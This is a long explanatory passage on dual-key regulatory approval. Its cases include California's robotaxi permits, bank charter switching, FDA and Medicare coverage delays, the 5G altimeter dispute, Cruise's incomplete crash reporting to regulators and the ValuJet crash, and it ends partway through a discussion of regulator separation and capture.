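The CPUC requires a pilot permit for free public rides in self-driving cars. This largely closes a gap in the charter-party rules, which cover transport "for compensation" and so, read narrowly, require no market approval for a company that gives free rides. Zoox's free rides in San Francisco avoid the DMV deployment permit and the commissioners' vote, but they are still subject to the CPUC. Baker's draft would also require companies in the Driverless Pilot to update their passenger safety plans before adding a new type of vehicle.

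A company that avoids approval this way also gives up its revenue. Electrek reports that Waymo gives more than 450,000 paid rides a week across several cities. At an assumed $15 a ride, making those rides free would cost about $350 million a year. A small company could not afford that for long, but Amazon owns Zoox and can treat free rides as advertising or research.

Payment is a poor trigger for requiring a safety approval, because free rides endanger pedestrians too. It is a better trigger for rules about refunds and misleading prices. Regulators can also read "compensation" to include more than money. The FAA, for example, has long held that a private pilot can be compensated with free flying time or with goodwill that brings in business later. If California read the term the same way, a company that gave free rides to build a customer base would be a charter-party carrier.

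### Choosing another state

In December 2016, Uber put self-driving Volvos with safety drivers on San Francisco's streets without a DMV testing permit. It argued, as Tesla does, that a car that needs a human monitor is not autonomous under California law. The DMV disagreed and revoked the registrations of 16 cars. Uber then took its cars to Arizona, which required no such permit.

The Tempe crash happened about 15 months later. The National Transportation Safety Board mainly blamed the distracted safety driver, but it listed Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing among the contributing factors. Uber later abandoned its self-driving program. *Uber Begins Driverless Robotaxi Tests In Bay Area* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that the company is now testing in the Bay Area again.

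The DMV's response to Uber shows that the rules can cover a car even when a human is monitoring it. Uber was testing a prototype that it intended to run without a driver, whereas Tesla sells its software to the public as driver assistance. That distinction is reasonable, but it depends partly on the company's plans, and Tesla also wants its cars to drive themselves.

States differ widely in how they regulate automated vehicles, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2025). Tesla launched what it calls an autonomous ride service in Austin in June 2025, when Texas required no special permit for driverless cars. That month, Texas's governor signed a law requiring companies to get authorization from the state's motor vehicle department before running driverless cars commercially. Tesla has urged the California Public Utilities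 Commission to study the laws of 15 states that regulate networks of self-driving cars as a separate category.

A company that chooses a more permissive state is not always evading regulation. Legislators may reasonably disagree about how much risk to accept, and a stricter state can learn from what happens in a more permissive one. Location also limits what a car service can gain from this choice, since cars in Austin cannot serve customers in San Francisco. But an AI company can often serve customers in one state from a data centre in another, so the approval requirement would have to depend on where the customer is.

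### Switching regulator

A US bank can convert from a state charter to a national one, under the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, or from a national charter to a state one. Converting lets a bank choose its supervisor, but unlike Tesla or JSX, the bank does not avoid approval altogether. The ratings study described earlier found that state examiners were more lenient than federal ones, so a bank can benefit from this choice.

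In March 2007 Countrywide, then one of the largest US mortgage lenders, switched its bank's regulator from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency to the Office of Thrift Supervision, which had a reputation for being lenient. Countrywide nearly collapsed within a year, and Bank of America bought it in 2008. The switch came too late to have caused most of the bad loans. A 2009 Washington Post investigation found that at least 30 banks had escaped federal enforcement action since 2000 by moving to state supervision.

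In a 2014 paper, Marcelo Rezende, an economist at the Federal Reserve, found that banks tended to receive better ratings after they switched charters. Banks that had switched also failed more often than other banks with the same rating, which suggests that their new supervisors had been too generous. If the better ratings had only corrected the harshness of the previous supervisors, the banks should have failed no more often than their peers.

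But a 2003 study by Richard Rosen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, found that banks that changed regulators generally earned better returns without becoming riskier. Some banks switch because fees are lower or because the new regulator understands their business better. The two studies measured different outcomes, and both could be right if most switches were harmless and a minority were attempts to escape oversight.

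Congress still lets banks switch regulators, but it made switching harder to use as an escape from enforcement. Under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, a bank under a formal enforcement order for a significant problem generally cannot convert its charter unless the new regulator has a plan to deal with the problem and the old one does not object. A similar rule could apply wherever a company has a choice of regulators, and it would not burden companies in good standing.

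### How to close the gaps

**Triggers based on function.** Although California already seems to define a self-driving car by what it can do, a car's SAE level in practice reflects the role the manufacturer designs for the driver. Software that needed help only once in 10,000 miles would still be Level 2 if the manufacturer told drivers to always watch the road.

The CPUC could look at how a carrier operates instead. For example, it could require a report from any company that controls both the fleet and the driving software and uses the software for most of its passenger miles. That would cover Tesla but not an Uber driver whose Toyota has lane-keeping. A company could still avoid the requirement by moving the fleet into a separate firm or by having drivers switch the software off often enough to stay below the mileage threshold. JSX similarly flies 30-seat jets to stay just within a regulatory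 threshold.

The FAA's definition of a scheduled flight already provides a functional test, so the agency would only have to remove the exception for public charters. It is harder to decide whether a 30-seat jet needs every rule that applies to a 180-seat one. The FAA has considered a new approval that would let it raise the standard without treating the two identically.

A rule could require a company close to the boundary of an approval requirement to tell the regulator what it is doing, without making it apply for permission. Judge Mason asked whether carriers using Level 2 driving automation should file a plan for informing riders, and whether small carriers should be exempt. Waymo supported filing, and Tesla accepted some notice to passengers, so this remedy has the least opposition.

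Telling riders about the software would reduce confusion over the name "Robotaxi", but it would do nothing for pedestrians, who did not choose to use the service. Telling the regulator would be more useful if the notice included miles, collisions and takeovers. The CPUC could then see whether the service was becoming more like a driverless one before deciding whether to regulate it as one. Giving notice is a small burden, but it cannot stop a dangerous service unless the regulator also has the power to act on what it learns.

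**Shared definitions.** A shared definition prevents two regulators from classifying the same service in contradictory ways, but a mistake in its wording affects both approvals. If the FAA and the Department of Transportation's economic regulators used one definition of a scheduled flight, JSX could not count as a charter under one set of rules and effectively as an airline under the other. In California, the CPUC already uses the DMV's definition of an autonomous vehicle, so when Tesla's software falls outside it, neither agency's self-driving rules apply to the service. The two agencies could share the definition for most purposes and still let the CPUC require data from a service that falls just outside it.

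## Delay and conflicting decisions

A company that needs a second approval may lose money in three ways. It waits longer before it can charge customers. It may have to produce new evidence because the second regulator asks questions the first did not. And the second regulator can refuse the service or attach conditions to it, even if the first approved it.

All three problems can appear as months of delay, but they have different remedies. Waymo's 198-day review in 2026 mainly took time, and an earlier start would have helped because the company only had to describe some procedures in more detail. Starting earlier would not help a company that had tested its product on the wrong patients, or one whose two regulators disagree about how much proof is enough.

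### Two permits for one car park

Two bodies that each hold a veto can block more activity than one would, even if neither wants to. *Symmetric Tragedies* (Buchanan and Yoon, 2000) describes a car park where one person sells green permits, another sells red ones, and every driver needs both. Each seller sets a price to earn as much as possible, without consulting the other.

Suppose the share of possible parking that goes ahead is 1 minus the total price. A single owner charging p earns p × (1 − p), which is highest when p is 1/2. At that price, half the parking goes ahead and the owner earns 1/4.

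If the green seller charges g and the red seller charges r, the green seller earns g × (1 − g − r). Her best price is (1 − r)/2, and the red seller's is (1 − g)/2. Both sellers are charging their best price only when each charges 1/3. Drivers then pay 2/3 in total, and only a third of the parking goes ahead. The sellers earn 2/9 between them, less than the single owner's 1/4.

Drivers and sellers both lose because each seller ignores the harm her price does to the other. When the green seller raises her price, some drivers stay away, and the red seller loses those sales too. More sellers make the problem worse. With n sellers, the share of drivers who go ahead is 1/(n + 1), so with three sellers it would be a quarter.

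These fractions are useless as forecasts because regulators differ from ticket sellers. Buchanan and Yoon acknowledge that officials may not be trying to maximise income and that the law may let them refuse only for a good reason. The model also leaves out dangerous cars, so it includes the harm a veto does but not the benefit.

When two regulators oversee the same product, each tends to ignore the burden the other imposes. Suppose a medical device would earn its maker $10 million before study costs, and two agencies each want a $6 million study. The maker could pay for either study and still profit, but paying for both would lose it $2 million.

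Regulators may do even worse than the ticket sellers. A permit fee is at least income for whoever collects it, whereas the time and money spent on a redundant study are lost. Ticket sellers can also merge or agree on a joint price, but officials who care about a mission have less reason to bargain. Buchanan and Yoon warn that a "genuine zealot" may not respond to compensation at all.

### Aduhelm

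In the US, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell a drug. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) decides whether Medicare, the public insurance for older and some disabled people, will pay for it. Most people with Alzheimer's disease are old enough for Medicare, so an Alzheimer's drug loses most of its market if CMS refuses to cover it.

The FDA approved Biogen's Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm on June 7, 2021, through accelerated approval, according to CMS's *National Coverage Analysis (NCA) Tracking Sheet*. This route lets the FDA rely on a measurable change that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit, before the benefit is confirmed. Aduhelm reduced amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains. Whether it slowed their decline was disputed, because Biogen had stopped two large trials early and only one later appeared to show an effect.

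Ten months later, CMS decided that Medicare would pay for Aduhelm only for patients in a randomized controlled trial, as Managed Healthcare Executive's *CMS Finalizes Narrow Aduhelm Medicare Coverage* reported. Medicare would cover similar drugs more broadly if they had traditional FDA approval, which requires evidence that patients actually benefit, and if doctors collected more data, according to CMS (2022). CMS wanted to know, among other things, whether the benefits outweighed the harms in the general Medicare population, according to Alzforum's *Drilling Down into the CMS Aduhelm Decision*.

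The payer had therefore asked for stronger clinical evidence than the safety regulator had. CMS said that cost played no part in its analysis. The FDA was deciding whether to allow sales, while CMS had to decide whether treatment was "reasonable and necessary" for its own patients, so the two decisions do not strictly contradict each other, though the distinction made no practical difference to Biogen.

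Patient groups objected, and the Alliance for Aging Research's *CMS Coverage Determination Harms Patients, Sets Troublesome Precedent for Access to Future Cures* (2022) argued that people who had paid into Medicare throughout their working lives deserved better. Biogen discontinued Aduhelm in 2024 and ended the trial meant to confirm its benefit, so nobody knows whether CMS corrected a false approval or made a false refusal.

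The effect is easier to judge for the next drug, Leqembi, from Eisai and Biogen. It received accelerated approval in January 2023, after a large trial had found that it modestly slowed decline. Medicare's restriction still applied because CMS had tied it to the type of FDA approval, and broader coverage began only when the FDA granted traditional approval that July. Patients therefore waited six months for broader coverage, even though the approval type no longer reflected the evidence.

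### How long devices wait for Medicare

Sexton, Perl and colleagues (2023), in *Time From Authorization by the US Food and Drug Administration to Medicare*, measured the same gap for medical devices and diagnostic tests. They started with 281 products that the FDA authorized between 2016 and 2019, mostly through its routes for novel products. For most of these, Medicare either already had a way to cover them or did not pay for them separately. The remaining 64 needed new coverage, and 28 of them (44 percent) had at least nominal coverage by the end of 2022.

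The estimated median wait for coverage was 5.7 years, after accounting for products still waiting when the study ended. The estimate is imprecise. Its 90 percent confidence interval starts at 4.4 years, and too few products had gained coverage to set an upper limit.

CMS's formal review accounts for only part of the delay. A national coverage decision typically takes nine to 12 months once CMS starts work on it, according to McDermott+'s *RAPID pathway speeds coverage but raises evidentiary stakes*. A company may also spend time preparing its application, running another study or getting a billing code, which alone takes 12 to 15 months. Requests may also have to wait for CMS to begin its review. CMS's *National Coverage Determination (NCD) Dashboard* (2025) listed nine requests in September 2025 that the agency had accepted but could not yet start reviewing.

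Company size mattered much more than the strength of the clinical evidence. After five years, 49 percent of the products with the best type of evidence at FDA authorization had coverage, against 28 percent of the others, and the overall difference in waiting times was not statistically significant. Manufacturers with at least 200 employees had coverage for 68 percent of their products after five years, and smaller ones for 19 percent. Large companies may have had products that were easier to cover, but such a gap is also likely if the second approval imposes a roughly fixed cost that small companies struggle to pay.

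Some of the delay may have been worthwhile. Sexton and colleagues treated access to an FDA-authorized device as desirable but conceded that collecting more evidence about Medicare's patients could justify a wait. Trials often include few older people with several illnesses, so a second study of these patients may teach doctors something new. A second study is wasteful mainly when the company could have enrolled them in the first trial. Orrick's *RAPID Response* (2026) notes that manufacturers sometimes had to run new, duplicative trials because the original ones had not produced what CMS required.

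### Reviewing at the same time

In the FDA and CMS's Parallel Review program, CMS begins its work before the FDA has finished. The program was fast for the companies that completed it. Cologuard, a colorectal cancer test, had final Medicare coverage 59 days after its FDA approval in 2014. FoundationOne CDx, a genetic test for tumours, took about three and a half months in 2017 and 2018. The FDA put the usual time at six to nine months, in answers reproduced by Discoveries in Health Policy (2024).

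Those were the only two products to complete Parallel Review, out of 97 formal requests by June 2024. Agencies that review together can also still disagree. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, described an analysis of 21 devices that would have been eligible, in which the FDA and CMS made equivalent decisions for only five. For the rest, CMS either refused coverage or set limits that were tighter or looser than the FDA's.

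Australia and Canada have used parallel review far more. *HTA submission strategies and their associations with rollout times* (Sola-Barrado, Wang and McAuslane, 2026) examined 229 drug assessments, 126 of which began before the safety regulator approved the drug. Parallel submission was associated with 14.0 fewer months between the first regulatory application and the first recommendation on public funding.

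Parallel review probably caused only part of that saving. The two reviews typically overlapped by only three and a half to six months, and the funding agencies took about as long over a parallel application as over any other, so much of the saving must come from how long companies waited before applying for funding. A company that has planned its trials for both agencies can apply early and is also likely to have a better application. Sola-Barrado and colleagues suggest this as a reason parallel applications were more successful.

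US reformers have been trying to get companies to plan in this way. In 2024 CMS set up Transitional Coverage for Emerging Technologies, which aimed for a decision within six months of FDA authorization and expected to accept up to five devices a year, according to the North Carolina Medical Society's *CMS Finalizes Rule for Breakthrough Devices*. But CMS did not help design the trials, so companies could still finish with the wrong data, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CMS, FDA announce new program to speed up Medicare coverage of breakthrough medical devices*.

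In August 2026 CMS proposed a successor, RAPID, under which both agencies would agree with the company on what the main trial should measure. If the device then improved patients' health, CMS would publish a draft coverage decision on the day of FDA authorization and aim to finalize it about 60 days later, or 90 for higher-risk devices (CMS, *Regulatory Alignment for Predictable and Immediate Device Coverage Pathway*, 2026).

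RAPID addresses both the duplicate evidence and the waiting, but for few products. It excludes diagnostic tests, devices already in trials and most devices that the FDA clears because they resemble an existing one (Newberger and Lenz, *RAPID Device Coverage*, 2026). More than 40 percent of the authorized devices in the FDA's program for breakthrough technologies had been cleared this way. RAPID could also delay other requests. When CMS is short of staff, it would put RAPID devices ahead of requests already on its waiting list, according to ACR's *Section-by-Section Summary of CMS Notice with Comment Period* (2026).

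Another drawback of a shared trial is that regulators reading the same evidence tend to make the same mistakes. CMS can limit this by adding its own questions and patients to the trial and judging the results separately.

### 5G near airports

A disagreement between regulators costs more when it becomes urgent after companies have invested. In early 2020 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) decided to auction the C-band radio frequencies for 5G phone service. Aircraft use nearby frequencies for radio altimeters, which measure a plane's height above the ground and matter most during landings in poor visibility. Verizon and AT&T spent $68 billion on C-band frequencies in 2021, according to 9to5Mac's *Government bureaucracy and mobile carrier secrecy responsible for 5G aviation mess*.

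The FCC knew about the altimeters. Peter DeFazio, who chaired the House transportation committee, wrote to the FCC's chairman in November 2019 urging him to reconsider the auction. The FAA also wrote a letter, but the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which coordinates federal agencies' use of radio frequencies, did not pass it on, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Communication Breakdown*. An opinion piece in The Hill, *Biden’s FAA must learn to work with others*, defended the FCC, noting that the agency had left a gap between the two sets of frequencies more than twice as wide as Boeing had suggested, and that the FAA had neither filed comments nor appealed.

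The phone companies needed only the FCC's permission, so this was not dual-key authorization. But the FAA had power over the airlines, and in December 2021 it prepared to forbid some landings in poor visibility wherever it could not be sure altimeters would work. The phone companies voluntarily postponed their launch (ITIF, *Filling Gaps in US Spectrum Allocation*, 2023). They switched on the service in January 2022 with limits around airports, and most of those limits ended in July 2023, after airlines fitted filters or new altimeters.

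Even basic data arrived late. Next TV's *Lawmakers Lay Into Agencies, Telecoms Over C-Band Aviation Interference Issues* reports that the FAA needed phone tower data that the companies had never before had to give the government. The agencies also argued over who was at fault, partly because of money. FCC chair Jessica Rosenworcel suggested to ProPublica that the aviation industry wanted phone companies to pay for new altimeters.

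The FCC could have announced limits near airports before the auction, and bidders would have offered less for the frequencies. Any limit imposed after the auction took something away from companies that had followed the rules. In June 2021 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found no clear process for resolving disputes between agencies over radio frequencies.

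### Ways to settle a disagreement

| Method | What it mainly reduces | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint review | Waiting and duplicate evidence | FDA and CMS Parallel Review | The agencies may still disagree |
| Deadline | Waiting | Australia's 17-week funding review | A hurried regulator may refuse |
| Designated lead | Conflicting decisions | The UK's PRA, which can block some FCA actions | The other regulator loses part of its veto |
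| Appeal to a third body | Conflicting decisions | A court review of a CPUC permit | It adds time, and the third body may lack expertise |

Joint review is the best place to start because it reveals disagreements while they are still easy to fix, but it can't settle them. If the FDA and CMS had reviewed Aduhelm together from the beginning, they would still have had to decide whether reducing amyloid was good enough evidence that the drug helped patients.

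A designated lead agency can settle conflicting decisions, but if it had the final say on everything, the other agency would only be an adviser and there would in effect be just one approval. A narrower rule would assign each question to the agency that knows most about it. In the 5G case, the FAA could have decided how much interference an altimeter can tolerate, and the FCC could have decided how to use the frequencies within that limit. This rule works badly when the agencies disagree about which of them should decide a question.

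An appeal would then be useful if the third body can examine the merits. Courts often do not examine them, as San Francisco found when it challenged Waymo's permit. A small technical panel with the power to choose between the two agencies' positions would help more, and the agencies might settle more disputes themselves if they knew the panel existed.

### When a deadline passes

A deadline means little until someone specifies what happens when the regulator misses it. In the earlier example, 20 of the 100 applicants are unsafe, and the regulator approves 90 percent of the safe systems it reviews and 20 percent of the unsafe ones. Suppose it can complete 60 percent of its reviews within 60 days and 90 percent within 180 days, and that safe and unsafe systems take equally long to review.

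| Deadline | If the regulator has not decided | Safe systems approved | Unsafe systems approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | Automatic approval | 75.2 | 10.4 |
| 60 days | Automatic refusal | 43.2 | 2.4 |
| 180 days | Automatic approval | 72.8 | 5.6 |
| 180 days | Automatic refusal | 64.8 | 3.6 |

With a 60-day deadline, the choice between automatic approval and automatic refusal as the default changes the number of unsafe approvals by 8, while tripling the deadline changes it by at most 4.8. A longer deadline nearly halves the number of unsafe approvals under automatic approval, but raises it slightly under automatic refusal because the regulator completes more reviews and gets some of them wrong. The default matters less as the regulator gets faster, and not at all if the regulator always finishes on time.

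Regulators and companies will also adapt to the rule for missed deadlines. If silence means approval, a company gains by answering the regulator's questions slowly, and an overworked regulator can protect itself by refusing on the last day. If silence means refusal, the regulator can block a service without giving a reason.

Australia's record shows why a quick decision may not lead to quick approval: a company that is refused and has to reapply loses much of the time it saved. Australia's funding agency works to a fixed 17-week cycle and reached a first recommendation about six months sooner than Canada's, measured from the original regulatory application. But 66 percent of Australia's first recommendations were negative, compared with 25 percent of Canada's. Of the 63 drugs that Australia first refused, 34 got a positive recommendation after the company reapplied, and the other 29 still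 had none when Sola-Barrado and colleagues finished collecting data.

A rule CMS published in January 2021 would have set the opposite default, giving breakthrough devices Medicare coverage for up to four years as soon as the FDA authorized them. CMS repealed the rule before it took effect because of concerns about the lack of evidence on Medicare patients, according to *Regulatory landscape of accelerated approval pathways for medical devices*. Latham & Watkins' *CMS and FDA Announce New RAPID Program for Medicare Coverage of Breakthrough Medical Devices* notes that RAPID does not provide automatic coverage. Its 60- and 90-day periods are targets, and a company whose decision is late keeps waiting.

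The right default when a review is overdue depends on what the regulator is checking. If the regulator hasn't finished checking whether a car can drive safely, the car should stay off the road, because a mistake could kill someone. If the overdue review is about how riders find the right car, the service could start on a small scale, and the regulator could still stop it later. An Australian government review proposed something similar for medicines in 2024. If a drug clearly helps patients but its value for money is unproven, the public system would pay for it temporarily while the company and the health department negotiated the price.

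## Who is told and who is held responsible after a failure

Cruise held approvals from both the DMV and the CPUC on October 2, 2023, when one of its driverless cars dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. Cruise's staff did not mention the dragging when they briefed the two regulators the next day. The regulators' orders, and an investigation that Cruise commissioned, show in unusual detail what happens after a failure under dual-key authorization.

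### The August vote

Less than two months earlier, on August 10, the CPUC had voted 3–1 to let Cruise charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. Until then Cruise could charge only at night in part of the city. City agencies had counted 92 unplanned stops by driverless cars, most involving Cruise, in 911 calls from the last seven months of 2022. They wanted the CPUC to keep the cars out of downtown, keep them off the streets at peak hours and let the fleet grow only in steps.

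The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC)'s *Resolution Approving Authorization for Cruise LLC's Expanded Service* (2023) called the stops concerning and acknowledged that "public safety is passenger safety and vice versa". It set no limits, however, because the DMV had already approved the cars for the whole city and had the authority to decide whether they could drive safely. The CPUC also found that Cruise had a good safety record, with no injuries in any reported incident. Yet an appendix to the resolution describes a June 2022 crash after which people in a driverless Cruise car and the other vehicle were treated for "allegedly minor injuries".

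The DMV did limit the fleet eight days after the vote. A Cruise car had collided with a fire engine, and at the DMV's request the company halved the number of cars it was running.

If the market regulator had refused approval in August, the car might still have been on the street in October. Cruise could already run driverless cars throughout the city at any hour as long as the rides were free, and the car that dragged the woman had no passenger in it. The market approval controlled Cruise's income, and perhaps the size of its fleet as a result, but only the DMV could take the cars off the road.

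### What Cruise showed each agency

At 9:29 p.m. on October 2, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman in a downtown crosswalk, threw her into the path of a Cruise car and fled. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the impact as a side collision and started to pull the car out of traffic, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour.

Cruise briefed five groups of officials the next day. The sequence below comes from a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise (2024) filed with the CPUC, and from software engineer Dan Luu's notes on that report.

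| Agency | First briefing on October 3 | When it saw or received the full video |
|---|---|---|
| Mayor's office | 10:05 a.m., video with connection problems | Unclear |
| NHTSA | 10:30 a.m., video with connection problems | October 3, 1:40 p.m. |
| DMV and highway patrol | 11:30 a.m., video with connection problems | October 13 |
| CPUC | About 12:30 p.m., phone call without video | October 19 |
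| City transport, police and fire officials | 3:30 p.m., video without problems | October 3, during the briefing |

More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the first of these briefings. The company planned to play a 45-second video, let it "speak for itself" and answer any questions. Only the last group, which saw the video clearly and watched it as many as six times, asked about the car's second movement. Senior Cruise staff had been wary of showing the video to the city's transport agency, which they regarded as a public adversary.

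The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) received the least information. According to its *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023), a Cruise employee told a CPUC analyst by phone that the car had stopped immediately on impact. Two days later the CPUC asked Cruise for details and video, and gave it 14 days to reply.

Cruise already had to send the CPUC a copy of every report that the DMV's rules required. But the DMV required its detailed crash form only for cars in testing, and this car was operating under the deployment permit. The form that did apply was a general one for all vehicles, which was due within 10 days and had no room for a detailed account of the crash.

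The agencies were also talking to each other. On October 11 the DMV told CPUC staff that it was trying to get a longer video. The DMV had the full video two days later, but according to the CPUC's chronology, Cruise gave the commission its copy on October 19. By then Forbes had been reporting for nearly two weeks that the car had dragged the woman.

### Cruise's account

Quinn Emanuel reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former Cruise employees and contractors. It concluded that Cruise had probably played the full video to the DMV, or tried to, and that a poor internet connection may have kept the DMV from seeing the dragging. The DMV maintained that the footage it saw ended when the car first stopped.

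Cruise's computer records could not settle whether the DMV had seen footage of the dragging. When Cruise brought a different video on October 13, a DMV official reportedly asked, "where is the 9 camera view?" This suggests that the DMV had seen a nine-camera video on October 3. But according to Luu, Cruise also had a 14-second clip with nine views that left out the dragging, so the official may have meant that clip.

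Cruise and the CPUC disagree about whether Cruise offered to show a video. The Cruise employee who phoned says he offered and the analyst declined. The analyst swore that the employee made no such offer. An internal message from October 10, weeks before the CPUC's complaint, supports the employee's account. By either account, the employee followed talking points that left out the dragging.

The investigators found no proof that anyone intended to mislead a regulator. They blamed weak leadership and a fixation on early news stories that had left out the Nissan. They also thought it implausible that Cruise would upload the video to NHTSA while trying to hide it from the DMV. That is a good argument against a company-wide plan, but a weaker defence of the employees who met with the DMV. Other employees recalled hearing that one of them had left the meeting relieved, saying something like "we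 dodged a bullet". Cruise and General Motors had hired the investigators, who interviewed no regulators.

### Suspension and settlement

The California DMV suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless testing permits on October 24, 2023. *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) gave four legal grounds, including the DMV's view that the vehicles were unsafe for public operation and its claim that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise could still test with a safety driver.

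Cruise's CPUC authority for driverless service stopped automatically. On December 1 the CPUC ordered Cruise to explain why it should not be punished for withholding information and for claiming publicly that it had shared the full video "proactively". Part of the case relied on the DMV's finding that Cruise had breached DMV reporting rules. The CPUC reasoned that Cruise had therefore also breached the condition that it send the commission copies of its DMV reports. The rest relied on the CPUC's own rules, which forbid misleading the commission. Leaving out an essential fact can break those rules even if nobody meant to deceive.

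Cruise offered the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) $75,000 in January 2024. On June 20, the CPUC accepted a settlement of $112,500, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days from October 3 to October 18, 2023, according to its *Monthly Activity Report* (2024). Claims Journal (2024) reported that this was the maximum the CPUC could impose and that Cruise also agreed to send collision reports to both the CPUC and NHTSA. The commission's December order had mentioned a separate penalty of up to $100,000 per offence for public utilities. At the maximum rate, the penalty for the same 15 days would have been $1.5 million.

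NHTSA obtained $1.5 million from Cruise over incomplete crash reports. Cruise paid another $500,000 to resolve a criminal case about what its managers left out when they briefed NHTSA, according to *Cruise pays fine, avoids criminal case for automated vehicle accident* (Lee, 2024). All three payments were for poor reporting, not for building a car that could drive off with a person underneath it.

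The suspension and its aftermath hurt Cruise far more than the fines did. The company recalled 950 driving systems and cut about a quarter of its staff. It also fired nine executives, according to Lincoln Daily News' *California regulator to hold hearing on GM self-driving unit Cruise*. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024.

### The reporting rules of 2024

The California Public Utilities Commission proposed more detailed reporting in May 2023, before the crash, and adopted it on November 7, 2024. Companies had been sending the commission quarterly totals of collisions, citations and complaints. *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) required the time, place and details of each one instead.

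Companies running paid services also had to send the CPUC unredacted copies of their NHTSA crash reports at the same time as they filed them with NHTSA. Serious crashes could require a report within one day. The federal order requiring these reports was due to expire in May 2026, so the CPUC authorized its staff to continue or change its own requirement if the order lapsed.

The decision also requires self-driving carriers to report two-minute stops. Companies must say whether each stop blocked a fire station, a transit line or a crosswalk, and when staff arrived if they were needed. They also report fleet-wide figures for all stops of 30 seconds or more. The same rules apply to companies giving free rides once they exceed 300 passenger trips in a quarter.

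The stop reports supply much of the evidence San Francisco lacked in August 2023. The crash reports would have helped less with the October crash. Cruise's one-day and ten-day reports to NHTSA omitted that the car had dragged a pedestrian, partly because nobody had told the paralegal who filed them to include it. The 30-day report, filed on November 2, was the first to mention this. Had the 2024 rule already applied, the CPUC would have received the same incomplete reports and would still have learned more from the video Cruise sent on October 19.

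### Passing the blame

Before the crash, Cruise had answered San Francisco's objections by saying that the DMV was responsible for the car's technical performance and the city for traffic violations. The CPUC agreed that technical performance was the DMV's responsibility, and the Court of Appeal later allowed the commission to rely on the DMV in this way in Waymo's case. After the crash, the DMV wrote that Cruise's silence "hinders the ability of the department" to evaluate the cars. In comments on the settlement, SFMTA told the CPUC that San Francisco relied on the commission for oversight and data.

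Most of these statements were reasonable. Cruise had described the law correctly, the DMV had more expertise than the CPUC, and a regulator needs honest information. But they left open how the DMV had approved a car that, after a collision, would pull over without determining whether someone was underneath.

Cruise's statements on October 3 have no bearing on that question, because the DMV had approved the car long before. The penalty cases were about reporting and did not examine it. Quinn Emanuel's assignment excluded the safety of the cars. An engineering firm did examine why this car moved, but Cruise had not asked it to review the DMV's approval. The blame therefore fell on Cruise's conduct after the crash, which was easy to document and clearly wrong.

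### ValuJet

ValuJet Flight 592 caught fire and crashed in the Florida Everglades on May 11, 1996, killing all 110 people on board. The airline had both US approvals described earlier, an operating certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and a fitness finding from the Department of Transportation. The National Transportation Safety Board, an outside body that investigates accidents and makes recommendations but does not issue licenses, examined the FAA as well as the companies.

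The board traced the fire to chemical oxygen generators in the cargo hold. SabreTech, a maintenance contractor, had removed them from other ValuJet planes without fitting the caps that stop them from going off, and had described them as empty in its paperwork. ValuJet could therefore blame its contractor, and the FAA could say that neither company had followed the rules.

In its 1997 report, the board named failures by all three as probable causes. SabreTech had not prepared, packed or identified the generators properly, and ValuJet had not supervised its contractor. The FAA had not required smoke detectors and fire suppression in that type of hold, although the board had recommended them in 1988 after an earlier cargo fire. The board also faulted the FAA's monitoring of ValuJet's maintenance.

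The FAA could not plausibly claim it had no warning about ValuJet. In February 1996 one of its own offices had recommended considering whether the airline should be recertified. The Defense Department had gone further in 1995, when it rejected ValuJet's bid to carry military passengers because of weaknesses in quality assurance. That review did not affect ValuJet's right to sell tickets to the public.

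The board did not list the Transportation Department's fitness finding among the causes of the crash. This is a little surprising, because fitness covers whether an airline's managers are competent and willing to follow the rules, and supervising a contractor depends on both. Soon after the crash, Transportation Secretary Federico Peña publicly called ValuJet safe. The FAA and ValuJet agreed in June to ground the airline. The FAA returned the airline's certificate in August, and the department found it fit again in September, over objections from the flight attendants' union.

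ValuJet fits only part of the pattern in the Cruise case. The companies and the FAA could each blame someone else, but the board's report made shifting blame much less effective. The fitness finding still largely escaped scrutiny. An investigator who traces the physical causes of a fire will reach the contractor and the missing smoke detector well before reaching an office that reviewed the airline's managers three years earlier.

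### The case for separation

An agency with a second job may find strict safety decisions inconvenient, which is one reason to separate regulators. The US Atomic Energy Commission had to both promote nuclear power and license the reactors. By the early 1970s critics, including some of its own experts, were accusing it of playing down doubts about emergency cooling systems. The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 abolished the commission, giving licensing to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and research and development to another agency. Speed was also a motive, because after the 1973 oil embargo President Nixon wanted a licensing agency that could approve plants faster.

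The Minerals Management Service had a similar conflict over offshore oil. It leased the seabed, collected billions of dollars a year in royalties and other payments, and regulated the safety of drilling. In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers and starting a spill that lasted 87 days. A month later, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ordered the agency split into three bodies, for leasing, safety and revenue. Since 2011, an oil company has needed the leasing bureau to approve its exploration plan and the safety bureau to approve its drilling permit. This arrangement is close to dual-key authorization.

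These break-ups removed a conflict of interest, but neither shows that two approvals are always better than one. A government could have moved promotion or royalty collection to another agency and left a single regulator to approve the plant or the well. The CPUC and the DMV are also a different case, because neither earns royalties from robotaxis.

In *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (1999), the economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort gave a more general argument about regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves the industry it oversees instead of the public. In their model, regulators learn things about a company that it would pay them to hide. If each regulator knows only part of this information, it has less to sell, so the government can keep it honest more cheaply.

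Suppose a company's product has two secret defects. Hiding both is worth $10 million to the company, but hiding only one is worth $2 million, because disclosing the other would ruin most of its sales anyway.

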